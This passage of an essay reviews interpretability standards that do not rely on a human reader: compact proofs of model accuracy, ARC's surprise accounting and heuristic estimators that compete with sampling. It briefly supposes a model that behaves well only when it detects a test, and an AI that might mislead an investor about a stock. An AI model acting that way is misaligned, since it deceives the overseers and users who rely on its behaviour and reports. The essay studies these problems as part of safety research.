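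They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's actual ones, so predicting the right outputs is not enough.

Every network has an explanation that satisfies all this. For any input x, we can write down each multiplication and addition that leads to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record, or *trace*, the "straightforward explanation", and note that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. It is perfectly faithful, because it contains the actual activations. But if the bank's network had a billion parameters, the trace would have about a billion steps, and a refused applicant would learn from it only that the network's arithmetic produced the refusal.

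Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the trace is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Only the second requirement depends on a reader. They suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. The trace fails this test. Brevity alone is too weak a requirement, though. They point out that a compressed file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand, and the statement "the output is y" is shorter than any trace. A criterion that doesn't refer to a reader must therefore also require the explanation to be useful for something, such as deriving facts about inputs on which nobody has run the model.

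Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation includes a human reader, and it relies on a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its weak form is that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given good enough explanations. They do not argue that the conjecture is true, but they say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. The best argument for leaving the human reader out is that researchers who do so do not need the conjecture.

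### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) scored explanations by the proofs they make possible. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had a single layer with one attention head, which sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

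The researchers worked out how one of the networks does this and confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 50 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 40. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weight, so the largest one dominates.

The theorem to prove has the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design with the trace of that calculation on the particular network's weights. A proof is better if the calculation is shorter and if b is closer to the true accuracy. At one extreme, running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, gives the exact accuracy. At the other, the proof needs no calculation but shows only that the accuracy is at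 least zero.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies between these extremes. To measure how much understanding a strategy uses, they counted its *unexplained dimensions*, the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the strategy's assumptions about structure are correct. Checking every input requires no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of 17 million inputs.

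| Strategy | Accuracy proved (average) | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Use the way the network's parts combine | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the full account of how it works | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The second strategy relies on the fact that, roughly, if one of these networks is right about certain simple sequences, it is also right about mixtures of them. To cover (10, 20, 50, 30), one can check sequences that keep the largest number and the last one and repeat one of the others, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The third strategy avoids checking even that many cases by simplifying the parts of the network that the researchers understand and assuming the worst case for the rest.

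Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Understanding also improved the guarantee when the length stayed about the same. One trick in the third strategy uses the discovery that some parts of the network hardly vary with some of their inputs. Without this trick, the proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9%. The guarantees were also better for networks that fitted the researchers' account more closely. So a computer can calculate a score that improves with understanding, without a reader having to judge it.

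The evidence comes from one toy task, and Gross and colleagues call the link between proof length and understanding suggestive. They also understood the network before they wrote the proofs, and the proofs taught them nothing substantially new about it. The method scores each proof on its guarantee and on the number of operations it takes, but gives no way to weigh one score against the other, so it does not settle whether a guarantee of 95% from 34 million operations is better than one of 70% from 2 million.

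*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends compact proofs for causal-mechanistic explanations from any source. In this method, a *verifier* program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. The paper cites two later projects that used the method, one of them on networks trained to perform group operations, such as combining two rotations into one.

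The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is noise. Even a good explanation leaves small errors with no visible pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. If 100 parts each contribute an error of up to 0.01, the worst case is a total error of 1, although errors with random signs would usually add up to about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

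### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees are not a workable long-term goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. The organization instead proposes assuming that there is no structure until somebody points some out. For example, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. A *heuristic explanation* combines known structure with default assumptions like this to produce a best guess. Unlike a proof, the explanation may have to change when somebody finds more structure.

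For the networks that pick the largest number, the organization wrote a heuristic explanation modelled on the second strategy in the table. The explanation estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Since a best guess guarantees nothing, one cannot grade it by the strength of its guarantee. The organization uses *surprise accounting* instead. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score of an explanation is

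total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and lower is better. The first term counts how many things in the explanation just happened to be so. This solves the problem of the two scores, because both terms are in bits.

The organization's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. Its top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a fair coin toss, getting "true" every time would be 256 bits of surprise.

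The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three out of four random pairs of inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where the halves first receive the inputs, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other has none, and after that both halves have NOT gates in the same places. Recording this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" from 75% to about 78%.

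Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation, because the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top. In a smaller circuit, the halves might be "A and B" and "not A, or not B". Whatever the values of A and B, one of the two halves is true.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
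|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

This scoring rule excludes the trace without mentioning a reader. The traces for all 256 inputs together prove that the output is always "true". But Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that each step of such an exhaustive proof seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was supposed to explain. The proof's total is 256 + 0, no better than having no explanation. They count the proof as an explanation, but a quantitatively bad one. If a network has simply memorized unrelated facts, however, a table of those facts may have the lowest possible total, which would make it a good enough explanation.

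The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the full explanation, but in the table of scores, it by itself lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. This creates a practical difficulty because the organization hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, and a search that accepts only clear improvements could stop at that point.

The number of bits also depends on which circuits one considers possible. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if AND and OR are the only options and are equally likely, but 2 bits if there are four equally likely kinds of gate. Nobody has found a principled way to make this choice for a real network, so the score is not yet fully formal. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) reports other difficulties in formalizing such estimates and turns instead to statistical models of a network's activations. The simplest version fits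 a bell curve to each layer, but that is not rich enough to explain arbitrary behaviour.

### Explanations for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explicitly replaces the human reader with an algorithm that uses the explanation to estimate how the network behaves on average. The Center expects trained networks to contain structures far too complicated for anyone to understand fully. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard to read, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be much shorter than the network.

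The usual way to get such an estimate is to run the network on random inputs, but this works badly for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million inputs in all, and multiply the three estimates.

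The organization's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that explanations can always make estimates at least as good as sampling. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where c is a context and x is the random part of the input. An estimator G receives θ, c and an explanation π, which may be at most proportional to θ in length. It has as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, up to a constant factor. The principle states that, for every network, some π makes

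E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where E is an average, Var is the variance, and the right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling.

The context c rules out another trivial explanation, in which π states the answer directly. That would work if G had to estimate only the bank's overall approval rate. But when c can be any combination of district, loan size and income, π cannot fit all the answers and has to describe something more general about the network.

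G must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it may never extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose that an initial analysis of a network with n binary inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would put it at 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for large n. The rule is useful, even though this result seems perverse, because an estimator that generalizes from tests would give the wrong answer for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise.

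A summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it does not do so yet. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the organization has no clear definition of "mechanistic". So even without a human reader, the criterion depends on a word that researchers apply by judgement.

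### Results so far

The clearest success is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which concerns plain layered networks with random weights. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs, then approximates the same statistics for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, if the depth is fixed, the algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the layers.

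In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples require. N samples would usually not include a single such event. However, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimized them for the hardware.

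These results test the estimator but not the explanations. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so π can be empty. The method does not yet work on trained networks, which are the important case, because the algorithm ignores statistics that training can make important. The organization has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, again for random networks.

Even tiny trained networks are difficult to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Of the three networks that *AlgZoo* examines closely, the researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest. Hilton reports in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) that even matching sampling can be surprisingly hard for such models.

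In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organization in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first, which Christiano thinks very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

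### Can people rely on an explanation they cannot read?

People have to decide whether to trust a model or contest its decisions, and an explanation they can't read doesn't seem to help them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such explanations to *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique that convinces people that a statement is true without helping them understand why. Their example is an AI that recommends a stock. A sensible investor would want reasons about the company, especially if the AI might be trying to mislead. Similarly, an applicant refused by a bank couldn't use a file as large as the bank's network, and it would hardly count as the intelligible explanation that European law requires.

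But someone who has to certify a model may need only the conclusion. Suppose a computer checked a proof that changing an applicant's district alters the bank's decision in at most one case in 100,000. A regulator would have to understand that statement and trust the checking program, but not follow the proof. The regulator would know something about untested applications that no sample could establish with certainty. The objection therefore holds for contesting a decision but is mostly wrong about certification, at least where a proof exists.

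Heuristic explanations are weaker here because a computer can't check them in the same way. *Competing with sampling* does not require the estimator to tell whether π is true, on the grounds that a trusted algorithm would build π while monitoring the network's training. This could work for a developer examining its own model, but a regulator who received a finished network and an explanation from the bank would have to take the explanation on trust. Monitoring the training may also be unavoidable, since *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that, according to most cryptographers, one can scramble a program so thoroughly that inspecting its code reveals no more than running it.

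Someone also has to state the question formally. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but "catastrophe" and "discrimination" are not, and no estimator can calculate the probability of something undefined. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the problem of specifying what a model should do the most neglected part of the organization's agenda. Even if no one reads the explanation, people still have to write and understand the claim it supports.

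The organization also hopes to use such explanations to flag answers that a model reaches in an unusual way, as it proposed for the diamond in the vault. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and according to *A Mike's-Eye View* it is mostly on hold. Even with a reliable flag, a loan officer would learn only which applications to look at again, and would still need an explanation that a person can read to learn what was wrong with the network's reasoning.
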